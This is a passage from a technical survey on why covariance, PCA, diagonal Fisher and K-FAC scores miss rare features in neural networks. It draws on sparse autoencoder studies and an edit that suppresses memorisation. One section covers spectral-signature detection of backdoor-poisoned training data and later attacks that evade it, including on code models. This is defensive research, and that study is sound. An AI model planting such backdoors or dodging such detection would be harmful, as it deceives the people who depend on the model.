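| Third cumulant | $pa^3 = 0.01$ | 0.0024 | 4 |
| Fourth cumulant | $pa^4 = 0.1$ | 0.0049 | 20 |

Each extra power of the amplitude multiplies the feature's contribution by ten but at most roughly doubles the standard error. The contribution to the fourth cumulant depends on how many times the feature fires in the sample. That would usually be between seven and thirteen times, giving a contribution between about 0.07 and 0.13.

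The fourth cumulant is harder to interpret with a real background, which has a nonzero fourth cumulant of its own. If the background has 100 active sparse features per token, the rare feature would raise the fourth cumulant from about 0.03 to 0.13, or from 0.18 to 0.28 if the background amplitudes are exponentially distributed. A million tokens are enough to measure either increase, but the researcher needs to know the expected background value to recognize it.

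### The threshold for an unknown direction

A researcher usually doesn't know the feature's direction and has to look for it among the eigenvectors of the sample covariance. Sampling noise is then a bigger obstacle, because PCA picks out the directions in which the noise is largest. With a million tokens in 4,096 dimensions, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance range from about 0.88 to 1.13 even if every true variance is exactly 1.

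Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, proved that a direction with extra variance becomes visible above this noise only past a sharp threshold. Their theorem covers complex-valued Gaussian data. Sakuma and Valeau (2026), in *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes*, give a version that also covers real data. Let $\sigma^2$ be the background variance, $h$ the extra variance along one direction, $m$ the number of dimensions and $N$ the number of samples. As $m$ and $N$ grow in a fixed ratio, the largest sample eigenvalue tends to

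$$\begin{cases} (\sigma^2 + h)\left(1 + \dfrac{m}{N}\,\dfrac{\sigma^2}{h}\right) & \text{if } h > \sigma^2\sqrt{m/N}, \\[2ex] \sigma^2\left(1+\sqrt{m/N}\right)^2 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The second expression does not contain $h$, so below the threshold the largest eigenvalue does not depend on the extra variance. *Data Field Theory* (2026), which reviews this model, describes the eigenvectors below the threshold as delocalised, meaning they spread over all directions instead of pointing along the signal. The same threshold applies to a feature that switches on and off, because whether the feature crosses it depends only on its total squared strength over the sample.

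In the example, the threshold is $\sqrt{4{,}096/1{,}000{,}000} = 0.064$, which is 64 times what the feature adds. The largest eigenvalue is about 1.132 with or without the feature. At amplitude 10, a feature would have to fire at a rate above 0.00064, or about 640 times in the sample, to cross the threshold. Just above the threshold, PCA finds the direction only roughly. A feature that fires on one token in a thousand adds 0.1 and raises the largest eigenvalue to about 1.145, but the cosine between the top eigenvector and the feature's direction is only about 0.75.

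### What more data can and cannot fix

The threshold falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ as the sample grows. It reaches 0.001 at about 4.1 billion tokens, and with enough data beyond that, PCA would find the feature in this example. A researcher who already knew the direction would need only about 8 million tokens to put the extra variance two standard errors above zero. Sakuma and Valeau note that when the number of samples grows much faster than the number of dimensions, every direction with extra variance eventually becomes visible.

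However, the feature's weight stays at 0.001 no matter how many tokens the researcher collects. The example made this weight easy to spot by giving the background exactly the same variance in every direction. Suppose instead that the background comes from 100,000 features of equal variance in random directions, so that the eigenvalues of the exact covariance already range from about 0.64 to 1.45. Random-matrix theory then gives a second threshold. Another feature in a random direction must add about 0.24 of variance to produce an eigenvalue outside this range, which at amplitude 10 requires a firing rate of 0.0024. More data does not lower this threshold, because it applies to the exact covariance rather than an estimate. Below the threshold, the feature slightly changes thousands of principal axes, and none of them points along it.

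Sakuma and Valeau studied a milder version of the same problem. In their model, two small groups of strong directions are randomly oriented relative to each other. The overlaps between the groups shift the true eigenvalues by amounts of order $1/m$, while sampling adds errors of order $1/\sqrt{N}$. Once $N$ exceeds roughly $m^2$, or about 17 million tokens for 4,096 dimensions, the shift from the overlaps is larger than the sampling error, and more data does not reduce it.

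Small weights also matter when someone uses PCA for compression. In the example, the total variance is about 4,096, so a method that keeps 99 percent of it can discard about 41 units of variance. About 41,000 features like the rare one would together contribute that much.

### How rare real features are

Most evidence on firing rates comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), where it is easy to count how often each latent (dictionary entry) is active. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) ranked latents by firing rate for three SAEs trained on activations from the language model Gemma-2-2b, with about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents. The middle of the ranking roughly followed a power law with an exponent between −1.0 and −1.2. With an exponent of −1, the 1,000th latent fires a tenth as often as the 100th.

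Peter and Søgaard also measured each latent's mean squared activation, $p\,\mathbb{E}[a^2]$, which is the latent's weight along its own direction in an uncentred second-moment matrix. It fell slightly faster, with exponents between −1.03 and −1.27. In both rankings, the rarest or weakest latents fell below the power law. But the far end of the ranking is poorly measured, because they used only 100,000 tokens and a latent that fires on one token in 100,000 would fire about once.

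Ayonrinde, in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), found indirect evidence for a similar distribution. On a measure of how well the language model still predicts text from the reconstructed activations, an SAE constrained to use its latents with frequencies inversely related to their rank did more than 10 percent better than one constrained to use them all equally often.

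There are several reasons not to treat the firing rates of latents as those of the network's own features:

- The average rate can be a design choice. Peter and Søgaard's SAEs keep a fixed number of active latents per token, which sets the average firing rate at 0.39 percent in all three. Only the shape of the distribution is informative.
- Many latents can represent the same thing. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, more than half of the latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, but almost all of these responded to a single direction. On one input, 95 percent of them fired together.
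- The rarest features may be missing. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) models SAEs as learning features in decreasing order of frequency.

Other latents are active often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies those that are active on more than 10 percent of tokens.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that large amplitudes tended to accompany higher firing rates rather than make up for low ones. They trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations with different random seeds. Latents that reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs fired on 0.44 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.18 percent for latents that reappeared in at most 5 percent. The stable latents also included more with very large activations. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026)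 compared two SAE designs and found a similar gap in firing rates. Latents that only the new design learned had median rates of 0.8 to 1.0 percent, compared with 2.5 percent or more for latents that both designs learned.

Gerasimov and colleagues' results also suggest that many rare latents should get a low weight. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because unstable latents fire less often, but removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to the SAE's reconstructions and to GPT-2's predictions. Automatic descriptions of the unstable latents referred to fragments of words in 38.9 percent of cases, compared with 11.3 percent for stable ones. But both measures of damage are averages over tokens, so neither could reveal a latent that matters a lot on only a few inputs.

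Nobody knows the true firing rates, so people who design methods and benchmarks have to guess them. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated artificial activations with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. They chose firing rates from 0.4 down to 0.0005 and average amplitudes from 5 down to 4, which leaves about 34 features active at a time. The most common feature contributes about 10 to the uncentred second moment along its direction, and the rarest contributes about 0.008, or 1,250 times less. For comparison, the average squared value per dimension is about 1.05.

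In experiments on artificial data, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*) found that an SAE's neurons learned features reliably when each neuron's firing rate was within a band around its feature's frequency. The band was narrow under heavy superposition. Because the frequencies in a real model are unknown, the researchers divided the neurons into ten groups with target firing rates from 10 percent down to 0.01 percent. Even the lowest target is ten times the firing rate in the worked example.

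### Spectral signatures: a minority that covariance can find

Covariance can reveal a small group of inputs if the group is far enough from the rest. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) uses this to detect poisoned training data. In the attacks it studies, an attacker adds a few images with a small mark, such as a coloured pixel, and gives them all the same wrong label. A network trained on this data classifies ordinary images correctly but assigns the attacker's label to images with the mark.

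Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the images with a given label are poisoned. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average activations of the clean and poisoned images, and let $\Sigma_D$ and $\Sigma_W$ be the covariances within the two groups. The covariance of all the images together is

$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\Sigma_W + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top .$$

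The last term is the $p(1-p)a^2$ rule again, with $\varepsilon$ as the firing rate and the length of $\Delta$ as the amplitude. Tran and colleagues proved that if neither group has variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, the top eigenvector of $\Sigma$ separates almost all the poisoned images from the clean ones whenever

$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $\varepsilon$ shows that the group's contribution to the variance must be at least six times the background variance. The two averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, and about 775 apart at $\varepsilon = 0.00001$. This condition is much stricter than the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché threshold, partly because it guarantees that the method can pick out individual images as well as find a direction. It is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not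 try to find the smallest possible constant.

Their method trains a network on the suspect data and takes its activations for all the images with one label. It then projects the centred activations onto the top principal axis, removes the images with the largest squared projections and retrains the network. Tran and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per label, by adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to one label. In the main set of eight attacks, the backdoor initially worked on 74 to 99.9 percent of marked test images. The method left at most 57 poisoned images when 250 were added, and at most 7 when 500 were added. After retraining, the error rate on marked images was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

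The attacks with 250 poisoned images show how much detection depends on amplitude. The method missed 57 images in the least successful attack, 24 in the next least successful, and none in the four most successful. This is likely because a network that relies more heavily on the mark also represents it more strongly. Tran and colleagues found that the same method failed on the raw images, where a single pixel makes little difference to the variance.

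Examining one label at a time also helps the method, because it multiplies $p$ by about ten. The 250 poisoned images are 0.5 percent of the full training set but about 5 percent of the images with the attacker's label.

Later attacks showed that the method can fail when the separation is small. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on poisoned images whose activations were barely separate from those of clean images, and in most cases the method found none of the poisoned images. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) tunes the method for models that process computer code and considers attacks that succeeded every time, even with only 1 percent of the training data poisoned. For a group of that size, the separation condition requires a distance of about 24 standard deviations.

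### Making rare features visible

One remedy is to compute statistics only on inputs where the feature is active. The simplest version subtracts the average activation on inputs without the feature from the average on inputs with it. The difference is the feature's full amplitude along its direction, plus noise, and this amplitude doesn't depend on how often the feature fires. In the worked example, 48 active tokens and 48 inactive ones would give a direction whose cosine similarity to the true one is about 0.61, compared with about 0.016 for a random direction.

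De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, built directions this way for 334 concepts, each from 48 texts that expressed the concept and 48 that did not. They then trained a language model to write texts that strongly activate a given direction. Given eight of these texts and ten candidate concepts, another language model chose the right concept 95.8 percent of the time, so the directions evidently captured most of the concepts.

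The drawback is that someone must already know the concept and label examples of it. At a firing rate of one in 100,000, finding 48 active tokens by random sampling means checking about 4.8 million. Labels help when they exist. On SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained classifiers on labelled activations and obtained an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.974, while the best SAE, which used no labels, reached about 0.88. However, they tested the classifiers only on the 4,096 most frequent features.

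A researcher who does not know the feature may still know what kind of text it is likely to appear in. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) computes each latent's firing rate separately for each language and looks for latents that are active mainly in one. Covariance can also be computed separately for each language. Suppose Welsh makes up a thousandth of the data and the rare feature fires only in Welsh text, on one token in a hundred. It contributes 0.001 to the variance over all the data but 1 within Welsh. If the background variance within Welsh is still 1, the feature crosses the threshold with about 4,100 Welsh tokens. Collecting those takes about 4.1 million tokens of the full data, compared with 4.1 billion if the languages are not separated. Splitting the data helps only if it concentrates the feature, so splitting by language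 does not help with a feature spread evenly across languages.

Reweighting keeps all the data but counts some inputs more than others. If each active token in the worked example counts a thousand times as much as each of the rest, the effective firing rate rises to about 0.01 and the feature contributes nearly 1 to the weighted variance. To choose the weights, the researcher needs a score that tends to be high when the feature is active, such as the probability that a text concerns a certain subject. Reweighting also amplifies everything else about the chosen tokens, and in the example the background contributes about 4,096 to the squared length of each of their activations, while the feature contributes only 100. With only ten active tokens, the top principal axes would largely reflect those tokens' backgrounds.

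Taking the largest value along the feature's direction also avoids the dependence on firing rate. That value is at least about 10 if the feature fires even once in the sample, whereas the largest of a million values from the Gaussian background would typically be just under 5. But the researcher needs a direction to test. Searching over all directions is useless, because every activation has a length of about 64 and so gives a value of about 64 along its own direction. A list of candidate directions is enough, because even with 100,000 candidates and a million tokens, the background would rarely exceed 7.

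The sample must also contain text that activates the feature. De Schamphelaere and colleagues developed their text-writing model partly to avoid this limitation of searching a corpus. They tested it on 512 SAE features, generating several texts for each and checking whether any activated the feature. With eight texts per feature, it succeeded for 97 to 98 percent of the more common three-quarters of features, but for only 62 percent of the rarest quarter. With 64 texts, it succeeded for 76 percent of the rarest quarter.

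## What diagonal Fisher and K-FAC scores lose

Fisher scores include the gradient, unlike a covariance matrix, so they can give a low weight to a strong feature that has no effect on the predictions. But they are still averages over data, and the two usual approximations, diagonal and K-FAC, introduce further errors.

### One mechanism in one weight matrix

In the notation used for K-FAC, the gradient for a layer's weight matrix $W$ is $g x^\top$, where $x$ is the layer's input and $g$ is the gradient with respect to its output. Let $x$ have $m$ coordinates and the output $q$. The weight connecting input $k$ to output $j$ then has the diagonal Fisher entry

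$$F_{jk} = \mathbb{E}\big[g_j^2\, x_k^2\big].$$

Now suppose that part of $W$ is a mechanism that detects one feature and responds by pushing the output in one direction:

$$M = w\, u\, d^\top .$$

Here $d$ is the feature's direction and $u$ is the output direction, both of length one, and $w$ is the mechanism's strength. Deleting the mechanism means replacing $W$ with $W - M$. The quadratic formula for the change in predictions gives an average cost of

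$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(g^\top M x)^2\big] = \tfrac12\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[(u^\top g)^2 (d^\top x)^2\big].$$

The derivations below start from a simple case in which the feature is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens. On those tokens, $x = a\,d$ and $g$ is either $\gamma u$ or $-\gamma u$, depending on the sampled output. On all other tokens, $x$ and $g$ are both zero. The estimated cost on one token where the feature is active is then $C = \tfrac12 w^2 a^2 \gamma^2$.

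### The average includes the firing rate

Averaged over all tokens, the full Fisher matrix gives the effect of deleting a mechanism as $pC$, where $p$ is the fraction of tokens on which its feature is active and $C$ is the average effect on those tokens. Suppose deletion lowers the probability of the right token from 90 to 50 percent whenever the feature is active, and the other tokens' probabilities rise in proportion. The Kullback–Leibler divergence on those tokens is then about 0.37 nats. If the feature is active on one token in 10,000, the average over all tokens is 0.000037 nats. A mechanism that is active on half of all tokens, and whose deletion causes a divergence of only 0.000074 nats each time, has the same average. As with covariance, this weighting is right only for questions about the average.

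The diagonal Fisher can also hide rare mechanisms under superposition, because a single weight takes part in many mechanisms and its score sums their contributions. For example, a weight might serve one mechanism active on a tenth of tokens and another active on one in 100,000. If both have equal effects when active, the rare one accounts for about 0.01 percent of the weight's score, which would be almost the same without it.

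### The diagonal ignores weights acting together

The diagonal Fisher scores each weight separately and adds up the scores. When a mechanism is spread over many weights, their effects on the output can reinforce one another, and the sum then greatly underestimates their combined effect.

For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, all four weights of the mechanism equal 0.5, and $x = (1, 1)$ and $g = (1, 1)$ on a token where the feature is active. Deleting one weight changes the log-probability by 0.5 to first order, so its score is half the square of that, or 0.125. The diagonal score for deleting all four weights is the sum, $4 \times 0.125 = 0.5$. But the four changes add up to 2, and half the square of 2 is 2, so the diagonal score is too low by a factor of four.

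In general, suppose the mechanism is spread evenly, so that every coordinate of $d$ is $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$ and every coordinate of $u$ is $\pm 1/\sqrt{q}$. Each of the $qm$ weights has a squared size of $w^2/(qm)$ and a Fisher entry of $p\,a^2\gamma^2/(qm)$. The diagonal estimate is

$$\tfrac12 \sum_{j,k} M_{jk}^2 F_{jk} = \tfrac12 \cdot qm \cdot \frac{w^2}{qm} \cdot \frac{p\,a^2\gamma^2}{qm} = \frac{pC}{qm}.$$

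For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this is about 16.8 million times smaller than the full Fisher estimate. The gap cannot be larger, because the square of a sum of $N$ numbers is at most $N$ times the sum of their squares. There is no gap for a mechanism that consists of a single weight.

Real layers also have other activity. If it adds the same amount $\beta$ to every diagonal entry and no correlation between the gradients of different weights, the full Fisher gives $\tfrac12 w^2(p\,a^2\gamma^2 + \beta)$ and the diagonal gives $\tfrac12 w^2(p\,a^2\gamma^2/(qm) + \beta)$. When $\beta$ is large, the two totals are close, but the diagonal still loses nearly all of this mechanism's own contribution. The diagonal can also be too high. If the effects of two weights cancel, deleting both has no effect, but the diagonal still adds two positive terms.

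*Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes keeping a single direction of the Fisher matrix, including its off-diagonal terms, as a more effective replacement for the diagonal when an image-generating diffusion model learns new tasks. A rank-one matrix can represent the combined effect of many weights, but only for one pattern of change, so it is unlikely to help with a rare mechanism unless that mechanism shares the dominant pattern.

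### K-FAC can square the firing rate

K-FAC keeps off-diagonal terms, so it correctly adds up the effects of a mechanism's weights. Its error comes from replacing the average of a product with a product of averages. For the same mechanism, the activation matrix gives $d^\top A\, d = p\,a^2$ and the gradient matrix gives $u^\top G\, u = p\,\gamma^2$. The estimated cost is therefore

$$\tfrac12 w^2\,(p\,a^2)(p\,\gamma^2) = p^2 C .$$

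In a sample of 1,000 tokens, the feature might be active once, with an activation of 10 along $d$ and a gradient of 0.1 along $u$. Their product on that token is 1, so the average squared product over the sample is 0.001. K-FAC averages the squared activation and the squared gradient separately, which gives 0.1 and 0.00001, and multiplies these averages to get 0.000001.

An error this large requires the gradient along $u$ to be present only when the feature is active. If other mechanisms also use that output direction, so that the gradient is present with the same strength on a fraction $s$ of all tokens, K-FAC gives $psC$. This score is too low by a factor of ten at $s = 0.1$ and exact at $s = 1$. K-FAC can also score a mechanism too high. If the gradient along $u$ is always zero when the feature is active, the quadratic estimate of the effect of deleting the mechanism is zero, but K-FAC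 still gives a positive score.

When outputs are sampled from the model, the gradient averages to zero for every input, so activations and gradients are uncorrelated. K-FAC's error therefore comes entirely from their joint cumulants of third and higher order, so it disappears when activations and gradients are jointly Gaussian, the case Martens and Grosse described.

The table compares the estimates for $p = 0.001$, $C = 0.5$ and a matrix with 100 inputs and 100 outputs.

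| Estimate | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cost on a token where the feature is active | $C$ | 0.5 |
| Full Fisher | $pC$ | 0.0005 |
| K-FAC | $p^2C$ | 0.0000005 |
| Diagonal Fisher | $pC/(qm)$ | 0.00000005 |

### Features missing from the sample

In practice, the average is taken over a sample that is often small. Li and colleagues describe a few hundred or a few thousand examples as typical for the diagonal Fisher. The chance that a property found in a fraction $p$ of examples is missing from a sample of $N$ is about $e^{-pN}$. A property found in one example in 10,000 therefore has about a 90 percent chance of being missing from a sample of 1,000.

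In *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds*, Sun (2025) used 8,192 examples to compute the exact diagonal Fisher of RoBERTa-base, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Many entries in the embedding layers were exactly zero because they belonged to vocabulary that never appeared in the sample. The largest entries were in the middle layers. Other language tasks produced similar patterns.

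These zeros are correct for the sample, but the model needs those parameters whenever the missing words appear. Elastic weight consolidation would still leave them free to change, and the pruning formula would treat them as safe to delete. The zeros are easy to notice because a token's embedding is used only when that token appears. Most other weights are used on every input, so their scores look ordinary even when a feature is missing from the sample.

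If the sample does contain a rare feature, the score can be far too high. Sun gives an example with a single neuron and heavy-tailed inputs, in which the relative error of a sampled Fisher estimate is unbounded. Sparse features cause the same difficulty. If a feature appears in a fraction $p$ of examples, an average of squares over $N$ examples has a relative standard error of about $1/\sqrt{pN}$. For a feature in one of every 10,000 examples and a sample of 1,000, this is 3.2, and the estimate is usually zero and occasionally at least ten times the true value. Sun's estimator, which combines gradients with random signs, has a bounded relative error, but only as an estimate of the Fisher matrix for the dataset it uses, so it can't correct for inputs missing from that dataset.

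### Nearly certain predictions

Fisher scores also shrink when the model is confident. The Fisher matrix with respect to the logits (the scores that softmax turns into probabilities) is $\operatorname{diag}(\pi) - \pi\pi^\top$, where $\pi$ is the vector of output probabilities. Its diagonal adds up to $1 - \|\pi\|^2$, which is zero when one output has probability 1. For two outputs with probabilities $1 - \varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the total is $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, which falls from 0.5 for an even split to 0.0198 at 99 percent confidence.

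The empirical Fisher, which uses the observed label, falls faster. If the likelier output is correct, the squared length of the logit gradient is $2\varepsilon^2$, or 0.0002 at 99 percent confidence. If it is wrong, the squared length at the same confidence is 1.96, almost 10,000 times larger. The examples a model has learned best therefore contribute least, and mislabelled examples can dominate. For RoBERTa-base, Sun found that the entries of the empirical diagonal differed from the true ones by an average of 54 times the true value, compared with 0.16 times for his own estimator.

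Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, analyze this problem for the last layer of a classifier. The gradient for the weights of class $k$ is the input multiplied by $\pi_k - y_k$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. When the model is confident and correct, this difference is close to zero for every class, so all the weights that produced the answer get low scores. To correct this, Liu and Chang reverse the signs of the logits while computing the scores, which makes a confident correct answer look like a confident error and gives the weights of the correct class a large gradient.

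Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, explains the problem more generally. He shows that the penalty with the full empirical Fisher matrix is a first-order approximation to requiring that each old example's loss stay the same. The loss on a well-fitted example barely changes when the weights change slightly, so the example contributes little to the penalty, even though later training may still make the model forget it. Wiest divides each example's contribution by the squared length of its output gradient, which removes the dependence on confidence. On ImageNet-R, an image classification benchmark, this raised accuracy by 2.00 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07).

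The factor $p$ remains even when every example gets equal weight. A fact that a model has memorised from rare text can score low both because few examples involve it and because the model predicts it with near certainty.

### Averaging or the quadratic approximation

When the model is confident, a low score is accurate for small changes, because a small change barely alters a near-certain prediction, but deleting a mechanism can be a large change. Suppose a mechanism adds 10 to the logit of the correct answer in a two-way choice, raising its probability from 50 to 99.995 percent. The quadratic formula estimates that deleting the mechanism increases the loss by $\tfrac12 \times 0.0000454 \times 10^2 = 0.0023$ nats. The actual increase is 0.69 nats, about 300 times the estimate.

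The quadratic approximation could therefore cause bad scores even without averaging. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, tested the approximation one context at a time, using a Fisher matrix for activations instead of weights. This matrix measures how a small change to the activation in a given context affects the next-token probabilities. In 99 tests on 11 models, the measured change in these probabilities after a small perturbation was between 0.948 and 1.224 times the change the approximation predicted, with a median of 1.000.

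Picozzi then deleted features that an SAE had found in the middle of the language model Pythia-410M. He selected 71 features on one set of contexts, and 57 of them were active in a separate test set. For each of 303 pairs of a context and an active feature, he set the feature to zero and measured the change in the model's predictions. The measured change had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the Fisher cost, computed beforehand for that context, and 0.896 with the feature's activation strength.

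In this experiment, the quadratic approximation put the deletions in almost exactly the right order, so averaging is probably the more serious fault in ranking rare features. For example, suppose one feature fires on one token in 100,000 and deleting it has an effect of 0.02 nats when it fires, while another fires on one token in ten and deleting it has an effect of 0.001 nats. The first feature's score is 20 times the second's in individual contexts, but 500 times smaller when averaged over all tokens.

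The evidence comes from one SAE and 57 features, all active somewhere in a small set of contexts, so it includes few if any very rare ones. A rank correlation also does not show that the predicted sizes are right. Each deletion removed only one of the 32 features the SAE allows to be active on a token, and the approximation may do worse when more of the network changes. In a separate experiment, Picozzi compared changes guided by the Fisher matrix with changes that ignored it. The measured advantage of the guided changes was 92 percent of the predicted advantage for the smallest changes and 76 percent for changes ten times larger.

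Fisher scores rely on a quadratic approximation of the loss, which may fail when compression changes a network a lot. In *Closed-Form Fisher-Guided Compression-Rate Allocation for Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Hofstee and colleagues (2026) multiplied each layer's Fisher score by the measured damage to its weights, and used the result to decide how many weights each layer of LLaMA-2-7B should keep. When they kept 80 percent of the weights overall, this did about as well as pruning every layer equally. When they kept 40 percent, it gave a perplexity of 52.6, compared with 10.8 for equal pruning. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.) Nguyen and colleagues attribute the failure to pruning some layers so heavily that the quadratic approximation no longer holds. That explanation fits the results, but their method also ignores interactions between layers,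 which may also have contributed. Merullo and colleagues relied on a similar approximation when they deleted low-curvature weight directions.

### Why these scores remain useful

Despite these errors, Fisher scores take little compute and often improve average performance. Li and colleagues avoided computing the diagonal separately by using the running average of squared gradients that Adam, a standard training algorithm, already keeps for each parameter. This gave similar results to the diagonal Fisher in all six of their experiments, but it makes rare features even harder to protect. With Adam's default settings, a gradient's weight in the running average falls to 1 percent of its initial value after about 4,600 steps, so a feature absent for that long contributes almost nothing to the average.

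*FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies the diagonal of the empirical Fisher to knowledge editing, which changes individual facts in a language model by adjusting its weights. The method estimates the diagonal from 1,000 exam-style questions and penalises changes to weights with high scores. AlphaEdit, the method it was compared with, protects existing knowledge by avoiding the directions with the largest second moments in the layer's inputs. After 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, FisherEdit scored 88.8 out of 100 and AlphaEdit 87.7. The score averages the success of the edits, their transfer to rephrased questions, and whether related facts stay the same (specificity). On two other models, FisherEdit led by 1.4 and 2.4 points.

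Much of this performance comes from limiting the size of the edits. When Yang and colleagues gave every weight the same penalty, the average was still 87.7. The Fisher scores mainly improved specificity, from 72.2 to 75.7. In a separate test of sample size, specificity was 74.2 with scores from only 50 questions, so a small sample provided much of the benefit. A sample that small would miss a property found in one question in 1,000 about 95 percent of the time. The scores seem to help by identifying weights that many inputs use, which an average measures well.

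Nguyen and colleagues' largest gains came from quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits. Their best method used each layer's Fisher score and its measured rounding error to decide how many bits the layer should get. The method needs only one score per layer, so errors in the scores of individual mechanisms within the layer matter little. With an average of 3 bits per weight, LLaMA-3-8B had a perplexity of 19.3, compared with 402 when every layer got the same number of bits. The Fisher scores and the perplexity both came from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, but average accuracy on seven tests of common-sense reasoning also rose, from 34.6 to 45.4 percent.

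## What disappears when low-curvature weight directions are removed

If K-FAC gives rarely used mechanisms very low scores, deleting the lowest-scoring parts of a network should hurt rare abilities more than common ones. Merullo and colleagues deleted these parts from OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, to stop it from reciting its training text. A memorised passage is a convenient stand-in for a rare feature, because weights that store only that passage do nothing useful on other text.

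### How the edit works

The edit changes MLP blocks, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. Two weight matrices in each block, the gate and up projections, read the incoming activation. For each such matrix $W$, Merullo and colleagues followed these steps:

1. They computed K-FAC's two matrices, $A$ and $G$, from about 20 million tokens of training text.
2. They found the eigenvectors $v_j$ of $A$, with eigenvalues $\mu_j$, and the eigenvectors $u_i$ of $G$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. They then rewrote the weight matrix in terms of these eigenvectors:

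$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j .$$

3. They ranked the components by $\lambda_i \mu_j$, kept them from the top down until the products added up to 60 percent of the total, and set the remaining coefficients to zero.

Each component responds to activations along $v_j$ and pushes the output along $u_i$. The product $\lambda_i \mu_j$ is K-FAC's estimate of the curvature in that direction of weight space. Suppose $A$ has eigenvalues 10 and 1, and $G$ has eigenvalues 5 and 1. The four products are 50, 10, 5 and 1. The first is 76 percent of the total, which exceeds the 60 percent threshold, so the edit deletes the other three components. This threshold can remove most of a matrix's components. The deleted low-curvature components are not necessarily negligible, because together they can hold up to 40 percent of the total curvature.

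The ranking also leaves out the coefficient $C_{ij}$. By the quadratic formula, deleting a component increases the loss by $\tfrac12 C_{ij}^2 \lambda_i \mu_j$, so deleting a low-curvature component can still increase the loss substantially if its coefficient is large. In the reproduction project *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, omrifahn plans to compare the original ranking with one that includes $C_{ij}^2$, using a one-billion-parameter model. The project provides code and target numbers but no results.

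Merullo and colleagues tried thresholds from 60 to 90 percent and combinations of up to three layers, and settled on layers 23 to 25 out of 32. Although the ranking needs no examples of memorised text, they used 500 memorised passages to choose where to apply it.

### What the model lost

For the main test, Merullo and colleagues collected another 500 training passages that the unedited model could recite. They gave the model 64 tokens of each passage and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. In a second test, the model had to complete the last eight tokens of each of 512 historical quotations.

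They compared the K-FAC edit with two other methods. BalancedSubnet, an unlearning method, trains a mask over the weights to make the model forget a given list of passages. The other method uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to split a weight matrix into components, without using any data, and deletes the smallest ones.

| Model | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on other text |
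|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| K-FAC edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| SVD edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

Some near-copies remained after the K-FAC edit. If a continuation counts as recited when at least three-quarters of it matches, the shares rise to 8.8 percent of the training passages and 23.8 percent of the quotations. The edit also raised the model's loss on ordinary text by about 0.18 nats per token.

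The damage to other abilities was uneven:

| Kind of task | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

These ranges cover a selection of benchmarks, and some of the other results were more extreme. On a test of multi-step arithmetic, accuracy fell from 29.2 to 11.6 percent, which is 40 percent of the original score.

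The clearest comparison comes from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The edit lowered the model's score from 78.0 to 64.8 without a source text, but only from 76.0 to 72.0 when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia page. The edited model could still find the answer in a text, but it was worse at answering from its weights.

Arithmetic errors could be similarly specific. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model repeated the original model's reasoning word for word, then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its score on GSM8K, a set of such problems, fell from 67.5 to 44.7 percent. BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more than the K-FAC edit did, yet it left GSM8K at 61.0 percent and TriviaQA at 76.6 percent. The rise in perplexity alone therefore doesn't explain the K-FAC edit's losses of facts and arithmetic.

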